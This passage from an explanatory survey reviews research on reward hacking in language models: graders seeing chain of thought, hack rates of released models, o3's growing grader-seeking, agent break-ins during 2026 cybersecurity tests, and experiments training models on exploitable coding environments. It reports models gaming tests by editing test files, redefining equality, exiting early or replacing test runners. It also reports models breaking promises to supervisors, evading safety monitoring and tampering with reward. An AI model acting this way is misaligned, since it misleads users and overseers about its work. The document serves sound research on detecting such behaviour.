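Another of Anthropic's errors let graders see a model's reasoning text, or chain of thought. Developers usually try to prevent this because a model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to write reasoning that looks good and leave out its actual plans. The error did not directly reward exploits, but it may have made them harder to detect. Baker and colleagues demonstrated this effect by penalising a model whenever a monitor found evidence of cheating in its reasoning. The model hacked somewhat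 less, but still at a fairly high rate, and the share of its hacks that the monitor caught fell almost to zero.

According to Anthropic, a technical error during the training of Mythos Preview let the code that calculates rewards see the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. In some cases, preference models, which score how good a response seems, could see it too. The error affected environments for operating graphical interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was unsure how much this had changed the final model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. The company later traced the exposure to several misconfigurations in its environment code, and this was one of the reasons for the freeze.

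Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for letting this happen more than once. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after a separate and much smaller error in the training of Opus 4.6, which exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. Anthropic had also trained an older model, Opus 4, with its reasoning exposed, apparently because the company had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

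Redwood Research thinks the larger error would have been easy to find. Someone who inspected 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have noticed it, if they knew that the reasoning was not supposed to be there. If 8% of examples contain the reasoning, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood estimates that noticing the problem would have taken a few hours, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a fairly reliable check on new environments.

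Redwood admits that it is guessing about what happened inside Anthropic, and that the error would have been harder to catch before the first affected model, when Anthropic might not have had a representative sample of its environments to inspect. It praises Anthropic for reporting the problem and notes that the company's safety case did not depend much on reading the model's reasoning. It worries most that the same carelessness could invalidate more important safety measurements as models become more dangerous.

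This kind of inspection would be less effective against exploits. Exposed reasoning is visible in every affected example, but a flawed grader looks normal until a model finds the flaw. Even then, someone has to read the attempt closely enough to see that it passed for the wrong reason. Redwood Research also suggests testing for exposure automatically by changing only the reasoning in a finished attempt and checking whether the reward changes. Exploits have no equally simple test because the grader would have to recognize honest work on the task.

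OpenAI made a similar mistake when it accidentally graded chains of thought during RL. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this affected 1.5% of attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood argues that even such a small share could matter. If the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader lowered its score each time, the penalty would apply to only 0.0015% of all attempts, but over a very large run it might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

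The scenario is hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to exploits. With the 4,096 attempts per update that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Super, 0.0015% comes to about six attempts in every hundred updates. Experiments would be needed to show whether so few rewarded attempts could change a model's behaviour.

### The two missing numbers

No developer has published the exploitable share of a production mix by weight, meaning the share of training attempts that go to exploitable environments. The share by count is a poor substitute because some environments receive many more attempts than others. Suppose that 8 of the 200 environments in a mix are exploitable, which is 4% by count. If those 8 are popular coding environments that each receive five times as many attempts as the others, they account for 17% of the attempts.

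The hack rate in the rest of the mix, where the graders are sound, is also missing. It would be the most direct evidence of spread within a real training run, although sound graders also push the rate down. The published figures average over both kinds of environment. For example, *Section 4a*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that about 0.2% of training episodes contained flagged cases of access escalation, such as reaching a command line from a restricted interface or recovering hidden information. If nearly all of these cases came from a few environments that rewarded escalation, they would be the result of ordinary reinforcement. If they occurred at similar rates in environments that never rewarded it, and had become more common there during training, they would be a sign of transfer.

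Developers probably have the records to work out what share of training episodes came from exploitable environments and how often models hacked in the rest, at least for the faults they have found. Anthropic could calculate that its reasoning error affected 8% of episodes because it knew which environments had the error and how many episodes each contributed. It could do the same calculation for its list of exploitable environments, then sort its monitor's alarms by environment to get a hack rate for the others.

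## Whether released models' exploits come from faulty training environments

Outsiders can test a released model as often as they like, but they rarely know which environments its developer trained it on. Their tests leave little doubt that reasoning models hack in settings the developers did not build, but it is much harder to tell whether the models learned this from faulty graders.

### How often released models hack

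METR, a research organisation that measures how much work AI models can do on their own, published some of the first figures in its 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which describes tests of OpenAI's o3. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one of these tasks, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that RE-Bench made hacking more likely by showing the model the whole scoring function. It adds that the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and that different software connected the model to them.

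In many cases o3 could tell that its exploits were unwelcome. In one run it planned to find the answer the grader had already computed and return it as its own. METR asked ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. Instructions made little difference on one optimisation task, according to METR results reproduced in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With the original prompt, o3 planned a hack in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when METR told it not to cheat, and it was 95% when METR told it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. METR made only 20 attempts with each prompt, so the difference is three attempts. GPT-5 responded far better to stricter instructions in tests by Zhong and colleagues.

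Developers now report their own models' hack rates in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. The following rates on impossible tasks come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, as reported in an outside summary titled *Reward Hacking*.

| Impossible tasks | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | None added | 45.0% | 37.5% |
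| Coding problems | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a graphical interface | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview, the newer model, hacked less in all four conditions. Anthropic's month-long repair of its environments can't explain the improvement, because it began in April 2026 and the card was published on 7 April. The company was already screening environments, but it presumably changed much else between the two models, so the card can't be used to work out how much cleaner graders contributed. Opus 4.6's hacking rate on the interface tasks rose when it was told not to hack, so the instruction seems to have backfired there.

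According to Rogero, METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. The model's reported hack rate therefore varies from 24% to about 80%, depending on the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, warns against pooling such figures. It asks researchers to state whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued once they closed the loophole.

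Newer models still hack. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The same month, the coding company Cursor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. Cursor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

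Rogero found no consistent relation between a model's capability and how often it hacks. Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same trend, except among Anthropic's Claude models. *SpecBench*, a benchmark of long coding tasks, found less hacking in more capable models. These exceptions fit better with the idea that a developer's training choices matter than with the idea that capability alone produces hacking. However, those choices include much besides the quality of graders.

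### Eight settings and four pairs of models

Most of these tests involve programming, which developers train models on heavily. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built a more varied set of eight settings, five of which involve no coding, for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They count an action as a hack if it scores well on the setting's own measure but the developers or users did not intend it.

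In the sales setting, the model has until the end of the day to reach a quarterly quota, but its email doesn't contain enough valid sales, so it can reach the quota only by recording an invalid one, such as a sale made by a colleague. In the data-entry setting, one of several task files is empty, and the model knows that the checking program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. The model hacks if it invents an answer without mentioning that the task was missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this in one run by summarising an article that didn't exist.

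In two other settings, detecting a hack requires a comparison. A customer-service model must give each customer a link to rate its performance, and the researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link for hostile customers than for friendly ones. An email assistant sees a message recommending a better email assistant, and the researchers compare how often it hides that message with how often it hides a similar one about a Slack assistant. The remaining settings are two sets of coding problems with one incorrect test each, and two sets of multiple-choice questions in which the prompt reveals that a wrong or harmful answer will score well.

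All the frontier models hacked at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Newer models have since replaced these 2025 models, so the ranking is weak evidence about the developers' current ones.

Sonnet 3.7's low rate is surprising, because Anthropic had discovered late in that model's training that it tended to reward hack. One of its hacks was to write code that handles only the particular cases in the tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's explanation that this came at least partly from rewards for the same behaviour during training. Sonnet 3.7 therefore carried a hack from training into use, but it did not hack unusually often across these eight settings. That is more consistent with the view that models learn techniques for similar tasks than with the view that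 they learn a general habit, although other parts of its training may have held the habit back.

The part of the study that bears most directly on cause compares four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, the developer made the second model by giving the first further reasoning training:

- DeepSeek V3 and R1
- Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2
- Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B
- OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT and OLMo-3-32B-Think

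The second model hacked more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned to reason by imitating the output of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had the smallest increase. The DeepSeek pair had the next smallest, at 56%.

Averaged over the pairs, hack rates rose in seven of the eight settings. They rose by 301% in the three coding settings and by 43% in the other five. The developers had trained all of these models on mathematics and coding problems, so hacking increased most in the settings that resembled their training.

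Some of the increase in the coding settings may reflect greater ability, because a model must be competent enough to carry out a hack. The earlier models had trouble making any progress in the data-entry setting, which the researchers count as coding. In the settings with an incorrect test, a hack counts only if the program also passes all the correct tests. Ability is a weaker explanation for the rise outside coding, where a model can hack by choosing the answer that will score well according to the prompt. However, some of the developers also trained their models on a wider range of tasks scored by reward models (models trained to judge responses), so even the non-coding settings may resemble part of the training.

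The measured effect of reasoning training varies widely between tests, as another pair of DeepSeek models shows. *EvalSafetyGap* gives the rates behind the comparison in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a 23-fold difference. In the eight settings, the rate was only just over half again as high for R1 as for V3. R1-Zero and R1 are different models, but both learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

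If reasoning training raised hack rates only because it made models think for longer, giving a trained model more time to think should also raise them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this by varying how much reasoning six models could do. All six hacked more at the high setting than at the low one, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The two Claude models hacked at least as often with reasoning turned off as at either setting. Longer thinking therefore seems to explain at most part of the increase from reasoning training.

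Many of the hacks also depended on the model having no acceptable way to give up. When the researchers told models in the data-entry setting to skip any task they couldn't solve, every model's hack rate fell below 3% except Grok's, which fell to 7%. A model maximizing its score would have kept inventing answers, because the checking program required an answer to every task. A similar option helped less in the coding settings, where even an explicit instruction not to write code for particular tests made only a modest difference.

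### One hack, several possible origins

Both models in each pair were pretrained on the same text, so pretraining can't explain why one hacks more than the other. It may still explain how the models learned about exploits and why the earlier models hack at all.

The remaining explanation is that something in the later training causes the hacking. That training may have rewarded exploits, or reinforcement learning may lead to hacking even with perfect graders. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't determine how much of the hacking comes from each. Outsiders can't separate the two by training comparison copies with repaired graders, because they don't have the original environments.

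METR nevertheless takes the hacking in its tests as evidence that the models learned to cheat in training. Its most suggestive example is a task in which o3 had to build a system for solving programming-contest problems. In many runs o3 wrongly assumed that the environment contained the answers and wrote code to read them. METR thinks o3 might have learned this behaviour by reward hacking in training. The models in Gui's experiment also searched for answers that could not have leaked. Searching for answers that don't exist earns nothing in the current task, so it probably reflects something the model learned earlier.

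But several kinds of training could have taught a model to search for answers. A faulty environment may have rewarded it for finding them. Or training on difficult tasks with sound graders may have taught it to examine every file and try every approach before giving up. This persistence is useful in honest work, but it would also lead a model to look for answers that might not be there.

If persistence causes hacking, models should hack more on tasks they can't solve honestly, and the evidence suggests that they do. Rogero reports that some models that don't hack on the standard tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* may do so on harder versions. But faulty graders in training should produce the same pattern, because training reinforces an exploit most strongly where honest attempts fail.

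Human experts offer a rough comparison with the models. METR paid experts to attempt its tasks and offered them more for higher scores, but it knows of only one case of a person hacking the way the models do. Being able and motivated to get a high score is evidently not enough to make most people cheat. METR cautions that the experts had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few of them did.

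Even if a faulty environment taught a model to hack, the model's use of the exploit in an outside test might not be transfer. METR believes that its tests probably resemble the environments in which developers train models to get high scores. If OpenAI trained o3 on research tasks with a visible scoring function, and o3 earned reward by bypassing it, then the hacking on RE-Bench is the same behaviour in nearly the same setting. METR's figures would still show that a training fault had affected the released model, but not that the exploit had spread to a different kind of task.

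Developers can sometimes trace a behaviour to its source, because they can look up what earned reward. Rogero recounts a harmless example from April 2026, when OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had rewarded a model for having a "Nerdy" personality, and the program that assigned the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The model learned to mention them, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of its answers.

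The later models in that case learned the behaviour by imitation. An exploit could reach a new model in the same way, even if every grader in its own training was sound. The OLMo models may be an example, since the first of them learned from the output of two other reasoning models. An investigator tracing an exploit in a released model may therefore also have to examine the training environments of the earlier models it learned from, some of which may belong to other companies.

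### Reasoning about graders in the training of o3

Researchers have studied several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, giving a rare view of a production run. OpenAI's metagaming study found that during capability training, the share of alignment-test responses in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI did not train o3 on alignment environments during this period.

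The model never made such remarks on capability tests, but its reasoning about scoring or oversight in general increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because on one test the metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched more often for a grader that it assumed was somewhere in the environment. But its conduct did not clearly worsen. In a test that gave it a reason to falsify its answers to a safety board, it misbehaved about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

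The study observed a very low rate of hacking in the training environments, though it gives no figure. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a model starts reasoning about graders because faulty ones have often rewarded it for cheating. The study does not establish whether the model's behaviour had come to depend on what graders reward, since a model can reason about a grader and then ignore it.

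Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of o3 from the same run. They changed what the model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and did not show a model acting on them.

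The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. Let *f* be a feature of code, such as double quotation marks in place of single ones, and let *R* be the share of answers that contain it. If *G* is the grader and *D* is the party with the opposite preference, the measure is

*R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* does not) − *R*(*D* prefers *f*, *G* does not).

A positive result means the model follows the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers used the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*), because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

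The documents describe users' preferences as well as graders' to rule out an innocent explanation. A model that learns only that graders like double quotation marks may assume that users like them too, and use them to please users. It can't assume this when the documents say that users prefer single ones.

The team repeated the procedure for three features of code and for every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. This required 36 fine-tuned models for each of four versions of o3. Averaged over 14 coding tests, o3 sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to anything it read in the documents.

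A similar experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete the task. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
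|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70. The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished barely changed its behaviour. The large effect came from the opposite belief. This suggests that the late version already acted much as if it knew the grader valued finishing above honesty.

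Højmark and colleagues acknowledge several limits. All the evidence about change during training comes from a single run. The tasks were mostly short, and on two of the four main coding tests the increase was smaller and less certain. They also had to adjust the documents and the fine-tuning extensively before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model could simply mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

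### What undetected hacks would change

Together, the two studies of o3 are the strongest evidence that a model can become more reward-seeking without many rewarded exploits. Sound graders can also reinforce a model's attention to the grading criteria, which does harm only when those criteria differ from what the user wants, as they did in the invented documents.

This argument depends on how well OpenAI could detect hacking. Baker and colleagues' monitor caught 60% of hacks without reading the agent's reasoning. Even if OpenAI's monitoring caught only that share of every kind of exploit, the true number of hacks would be about 1.7 times the number observed, so a very low observed rate would still mean a low true rate.

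It would be a bigger problem if the monitor missed whole classes of exploit, as Anthropic's review of its environments did. If such exploits were common in o3's training and earned reward, faulty graders could explain the rise in reward-seeking after all. No one outside OpenAI can estimate how common they were, because the observed rate excludes them.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that small violations can be much more common than recognised hacks. Anthropic used a classifier to search the training of five recent models for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, reasoned that it could ignore it, and then broke it. The classifier flagged roughly 2–4% of episodes. In the training of Claude Mythos 5, the most common justification, used in 42% of flagged episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation.

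Anthropic doesn't report how many of these episodes earned reward. If graders had regularly rewarded the violations, the violations should have become more common during training, but their frequency stayed level or fell. Anthropic's figures therefore make it plausible that o3's training included many shortcuts that OpenAI did not count as hacking, but they also give some reason to doubt that training reinforces such shortcuts.

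Rewarded exploits can still have a large effect where they are frequent. Højmark and colleagues also applied their method to two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to edit the test files. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the hacking version of GPT-OSS 120b, compared with 33 in the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits, so the researchers infer that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders.

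That inference supports the view that exploits teach a general habit, but the comparison has the same weakness as the one using four pairs of released models. The models that learned to hack also received more reinforcement learning than the originals, and o3 became more reward-seeking during training in which OpenAI saw little hacking, so the exploits may account for only part of the increase.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

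The cause is similarly uncertain for the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents involving Claude models, all in tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. It was most concerned by what it calls biased reasoning, in which Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic searched the model's training for the cause and found no single one. Milder versions of the behaviour occurred in training but did not increase, so it concluded that its environments did not obviously reward them. It is more confident that the behaviour came partly from leaving out some environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. A copy of Mythos 5 trained with more of these environments averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of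 biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. Some models also do worse than others on a related behaviour, trying to get out of a restricted environment during simulated coding work. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason but has not confirmed this. Its best evidence is a simplified simulation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Like the simulations by Qi and colleagues, this result makes training faults a credible cause but does not establish what caused the real attack. Rogero argues that OpenAI reinforced the behaviour by continuing to train its models while they were misusing one of its internal systems. This is also conjecture, because Rogero's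 account does not establish that the misuse earned the models reward.

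## Controlled training on exploitable environments and tests on new ones

Researchers who build their own training environments know which exploits were rewarded, so they can test the trained model in settings where exploits were never rewarded. Most of these experiments use open-weight models and far fewer environments than a developer would. The experiments differ in how much information about the exploits the model had beforehand and in how closely the tests resemble the training environments.

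### Exploits the models knew about in advance

MacDiarmid and colleagues trained their models in coding environments from Anthropic's production mix. Golechha and colleagues, who later reproduced the experiment, describe three exploits that worked there. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the expected answer succeeded. It could exit with the code for success before the tests checked anything. Or it could change a configuration file so that the testing software reported a pass. Each exploit works on any problem in the environment, so a model can memorise it.

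Either the prompt or invented documents described these exploits to the models before reinforcement learning began. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without being told about them.

Golechha and colleagues trained four open-weight models on programming-contest problems with the same three exploits. The models were the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them, all four models still learned to use them in most runs.

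In a second version of the experiment, the models learned about the exploits from about 70,000 invented documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, these models named at least one of the three exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for models not trained on the documents. But they almost never used the exploits on coding problems before reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning rewarded the exploits, both Olmo models learned to use them, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

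The GPT-OSS models probably failed because they didn't try the exploits often enough for training to reinforce them. Both were able to learn the exploits, since they did so when the prompt described them. GPT-OSS 120b also discovered exploits without help in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. Reading about an exploit is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to start using it.

Golechha and colleagues had to adjust their runs to get consistent hacking. They chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and they had the models trained on documents make more attempts at each one. An experiment tuned this way can show what happens once a model hacks, but not how often hacking would arise in an ordinary run.

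It also can't show how far hacking spreads, because the tests that Golechha and colleagues took from the original experiment measure wider misconduct. Among the models that had learned about the exploits only from documents, the worst run misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across these tests, mostly because it misbehaved 65% of the time on one of them, "Frame Colleague". Golechha and colleagues also trained copies of their models in the same environments with the exploits disabled. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo copy became slightly more prone to misconduct too, so the exploits did not cause all of the increase. Yudelson and Ivanov ran six of the original tests on their own models and found misconduct scores of about zero, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training.

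### New coding tasks with readable tests

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training four small open models on 1,461 contest problems with a leaky grader, and keeping another 163 problems for testing. A strict grader also checks each submission but does not affect the reward. The hack rate can be estimated as *L* − *S*, where *L* is the share of submissions that the leaky grader passes and *S* is the share that the strict one passes. The 163 test problems use the same leaky grader as the training problems, so they are not a held-out environment, and hacking on them would not be transfer.

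The difference *L* − *S* can also overstate hacking. EleutherAI used a similar pair of graders and found that many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker grader missed.

ImpossibleBench has its own graders as well as its own tasks, which makes it a better held-out test. Zhong and colleagues let the model read and edit the test files and make up to ten submissions, and they tell it which tests failed after each one. They found four ways to pass:

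- editing the tests
- redefining equality so that every comparison succeeds
- keeping a hidden record, such as a count of calls, so that a function can return different results for the same input
- recognising a particular test and returning the value it expects

Three of these methods also appeared in the training runs. Golechha and colleagues' environments rewarded redefining equality, and in Yudelson and Ivanov's main environment, GPT-OSS 120b most often hacked by overwriting tests and returning the expected outputs. A model from either experiment could therefore score highly on ImpossibleBench without inventing a new exploit. A rise in the overall score shows that exploits carry over to new tasks and graders, as the toolkit view predicts, but more frequent use of methods that training never rewarded would be better evidence for a general habit.

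ImpossibleBench scores also depend on whether the model can see the tests and whether it can ask for help. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. When they let the model stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The same option would be useful in tests of models trained on exploits, since a model that hacks only because it can't finish the task any other way should ask for help instead.

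Zhong and colleagues had no standard solutions for the LiveCodeBench problems used to make the benchmark's easier half, so they couldn't check that each altered version was impossible. If a few altered versions can be solved honestly, a model that has only become better at coding will appear to hack slightly more.

Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models no documents or hints about exploits. They adapted existing coding environments, such as SWE-Fixer, and built new ones that they designed so no single exploit would work everywhere. In one of these, the tests had nothing in common except that each was a command that returned an exit code of zero on success. Both models still found an exploit that worked on all of them. The most extreme exploit replaced the programs that ran the tests, such as bash and Python, with dummies that always returned zero.

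After this training, both models tried exploits much more often on held-out tests, including ImpossibleBench, and succeeded more often. Another 50 or so training steps under a prompt that forbade hacking (the reverse of inoculation prompting, which permits it) produced slightly more hacking on ImpossibleBench. However, Yudelson and Ivanov compared the trained models with the originals, not with copies trained on repaired graders, so coding practice may account for some of the rise.

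*It's Just a Small Weapon* trains the smaller GPT-OSS 20b in some of the same environments, then tests it on the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench with and without the tools available in training. This is a good way to study similarity because the setting changes while the problems stay the same. Techniques that rely on opening or replacing files should disappear without the tools, but a habit of satisfying graders could still lead the model to write code for particular tests.

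*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives more exact figures for a different held-out test, HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Three Qwen models were trained on synthetic examples and then with reinforcement learning in the Countdown-Code environment. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hack rate on HumanEval rose from 3% before training to 38% after both stages. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3% after the synthetic examples but rose to 17% after reinforcement learning.

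The exploits that worked on HumanEval differed from those in the training environment, so the models were not just repeating a memorised trick. Qwen3-8B's rate was still near zero after training on the examples, so reinforcement learning must account for most of its increase. But *Countdown-Code*, like Yudelson and Ivanov's study, compares each model with earlier stages of its training.

EleutherAI tested new exploits more systematically by fine-tuning models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then testing them on 13 other kinds. Each problem contained a clue to its flaw, disguised as something like a log or an error message. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20b and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of the new ones. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

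The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS was far more likely to use them. Showing this difference required measuring hack rates both with and without the request. Both models had learned by imitation, but EleutherAI found a similarly weak tendency to hack in reinforcement learning, where 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Countdown-Code* did learn to hack, perhaps because it had been given synthetic examples first. Results from one family of models may therefore generalize poorly to another, or even to the same model after different preparation.

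### Settings that look less like the training

Yudelson and Ivanov also tested their models in environments that were less like the training ones. In one, the model had to speed up parallel calculations, and they expected it to cheat by obtaining more processors than it was allowed. Hacking there increased steadily over the training run, although the model never trained in that environment. Its main exploit, which they hadn't expected, was to do long calculations in advance and reuse the results while the timer was running.

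They present this as a new exploit for that environment, but it was probably not new to the model, because their list of hacks from training includes calculating answers before a timer starts. The model seems to have recognised that a trick it already knew would work in a new environment. That takes more than memorisation, but it doesn't require a general search for flaws.

Other environments produced much less hacking. Yudelson and Ivanov expected the models to succeed every time in `log_hacks`, because it resembled part of the training, but the models failed to find the exploit. In `maze`, a model could have searched the file system, found the file that calculated its reward and seen that the reward was easy to game. It seldom looked, but the few times it found the file, it gamed the reward successfully.

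The results from `maze` show why a low hack rate can be hard to interpret. Where a model has to find a flaw before it can use it,

hack rate = P(finds the flaw) × P(uses it, given that it has found it).

A model that finds the flaw in 5% of attempts and always uses it has the same 5% hack rate as a model that always finds the flaw but uses it only 5% of the time. If the flaw were in plain view, the first model would hack every time and the second would still hack 5% of the time. In `maze`, the trained model was more like the first. It failed mainly at exploration, and a more capable or more persistent model might not have the same limitation.

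Yudelson and Ivanov also suggest that a small training penalty for long attempts could explain why the models rarely explored. In a number-guessing environment, both models took the most rewarded action once they had discovered it, but they seldom explored enough to discover it. The uneven spread of reward hacking is therefore weaker evidence against a general interest in reward than it first appears. It is still evidence against a strong interest, because a model intent on reward would have kept exploring.

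The trained models also cheated more outside software, both in a chess test against the engine Stockfish and on the non-software parts of School of Reward Hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov describe this spread as real but limited. They found that hacking increased most in environments that resembled the training or made it fairly obvious how the model would be scored.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied regulations, which are very different from coding tasks. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, to devise strategies for getting high scores under a set of rules. In one environment, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. The model's strategy included buying a cheaper ticket to a farther city and leaving the plane at the connection.

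Liu and colleagues' collection contains 72 environments. They based 32 on real regulations whose loopholes governments or other institutions later closed. They built another 20 around planted loopholes in invented institutions. The remaining 20 are versions of those invented environments with the same underlying logic but fantasy or science-fiction settings. The prompt included the scoring rules but did not reveal the loopholes, except for any that the model had already found and was no longer allowed to use.

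A second language model simulated what would happen under each strategy and calculated the score. Liu and colleagues measured success by recall, the share of known loopholes that appear among the strategies a model produces. The best version of the model trained only on the historical regulations scored more than 15 percentage points higher on both other sets than a model trained directly on those sets.

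However, direct training is a weak standard. The table compares the directly trained model with the original model, which had the same number of tries but no training.

| Method | Recall, invented institutions | Recall, fictional settings |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Direct training on the set | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Best version trained on historical rules | More than 67% | More than 67% |

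Training on historical rules improved recall over the original model by at least 22 points for the invented institutions. In the fictional settings, where direct training did worse than no training, the minimum gain over the original model was only about 6 points. Choosing the best of several versions by its test score also makes the gain look larger than it would be for a version chosen in advance.

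The two test sets are not independent, since each fictional setting has the same loopholes as one of the invented institutions. Every test environment covers new subject matter but keeps the prompt format, simulator and way of earning reward used in training.

A larger problem is that recall measures only how many loopholes a model can find. The task was to score as highly as possible within the written rules, so the model never had to choose between an honest solution and an exploit. The experiment suggests that practice at finding loopholes helps a model find them in new subjects, but it does not show that the model becomes more inclined to use them against a user's wishes, which is the part of transfer that matters most for a coding assistant.

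In simulations, the model that Anthropic had trained on 80 exploitable environments was willing to tamper with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. This account relies on the summary in Anthropic's post of 31 August 2026, which doesn't mention a copy of the model trained on repaired environments.

### Exploits that were never rewarded

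In the coding experiments, researchers can rarely be sure that an exploit in a new environment is unrelated to those that training rewarded. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), had more control because they invented the grader's flaws. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and a list of 52 fictional biases in reward models. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish.

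The researchers first trained Haiku on invented documents that described all 52 biases. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first with demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, and held back the other five. One of the five was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The demonstrations contained no requests where a held-back bias could apply, and exploiting one did not change the reward.

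Marks and colleagues measured how often the model exploited a bias in responses where that bias could apply. Training on the documents alone hardly changed this rate. Once training began to reward 47 of the biases, the model also exploited the other five much more often. Results were similar when they held out two other sets of five.

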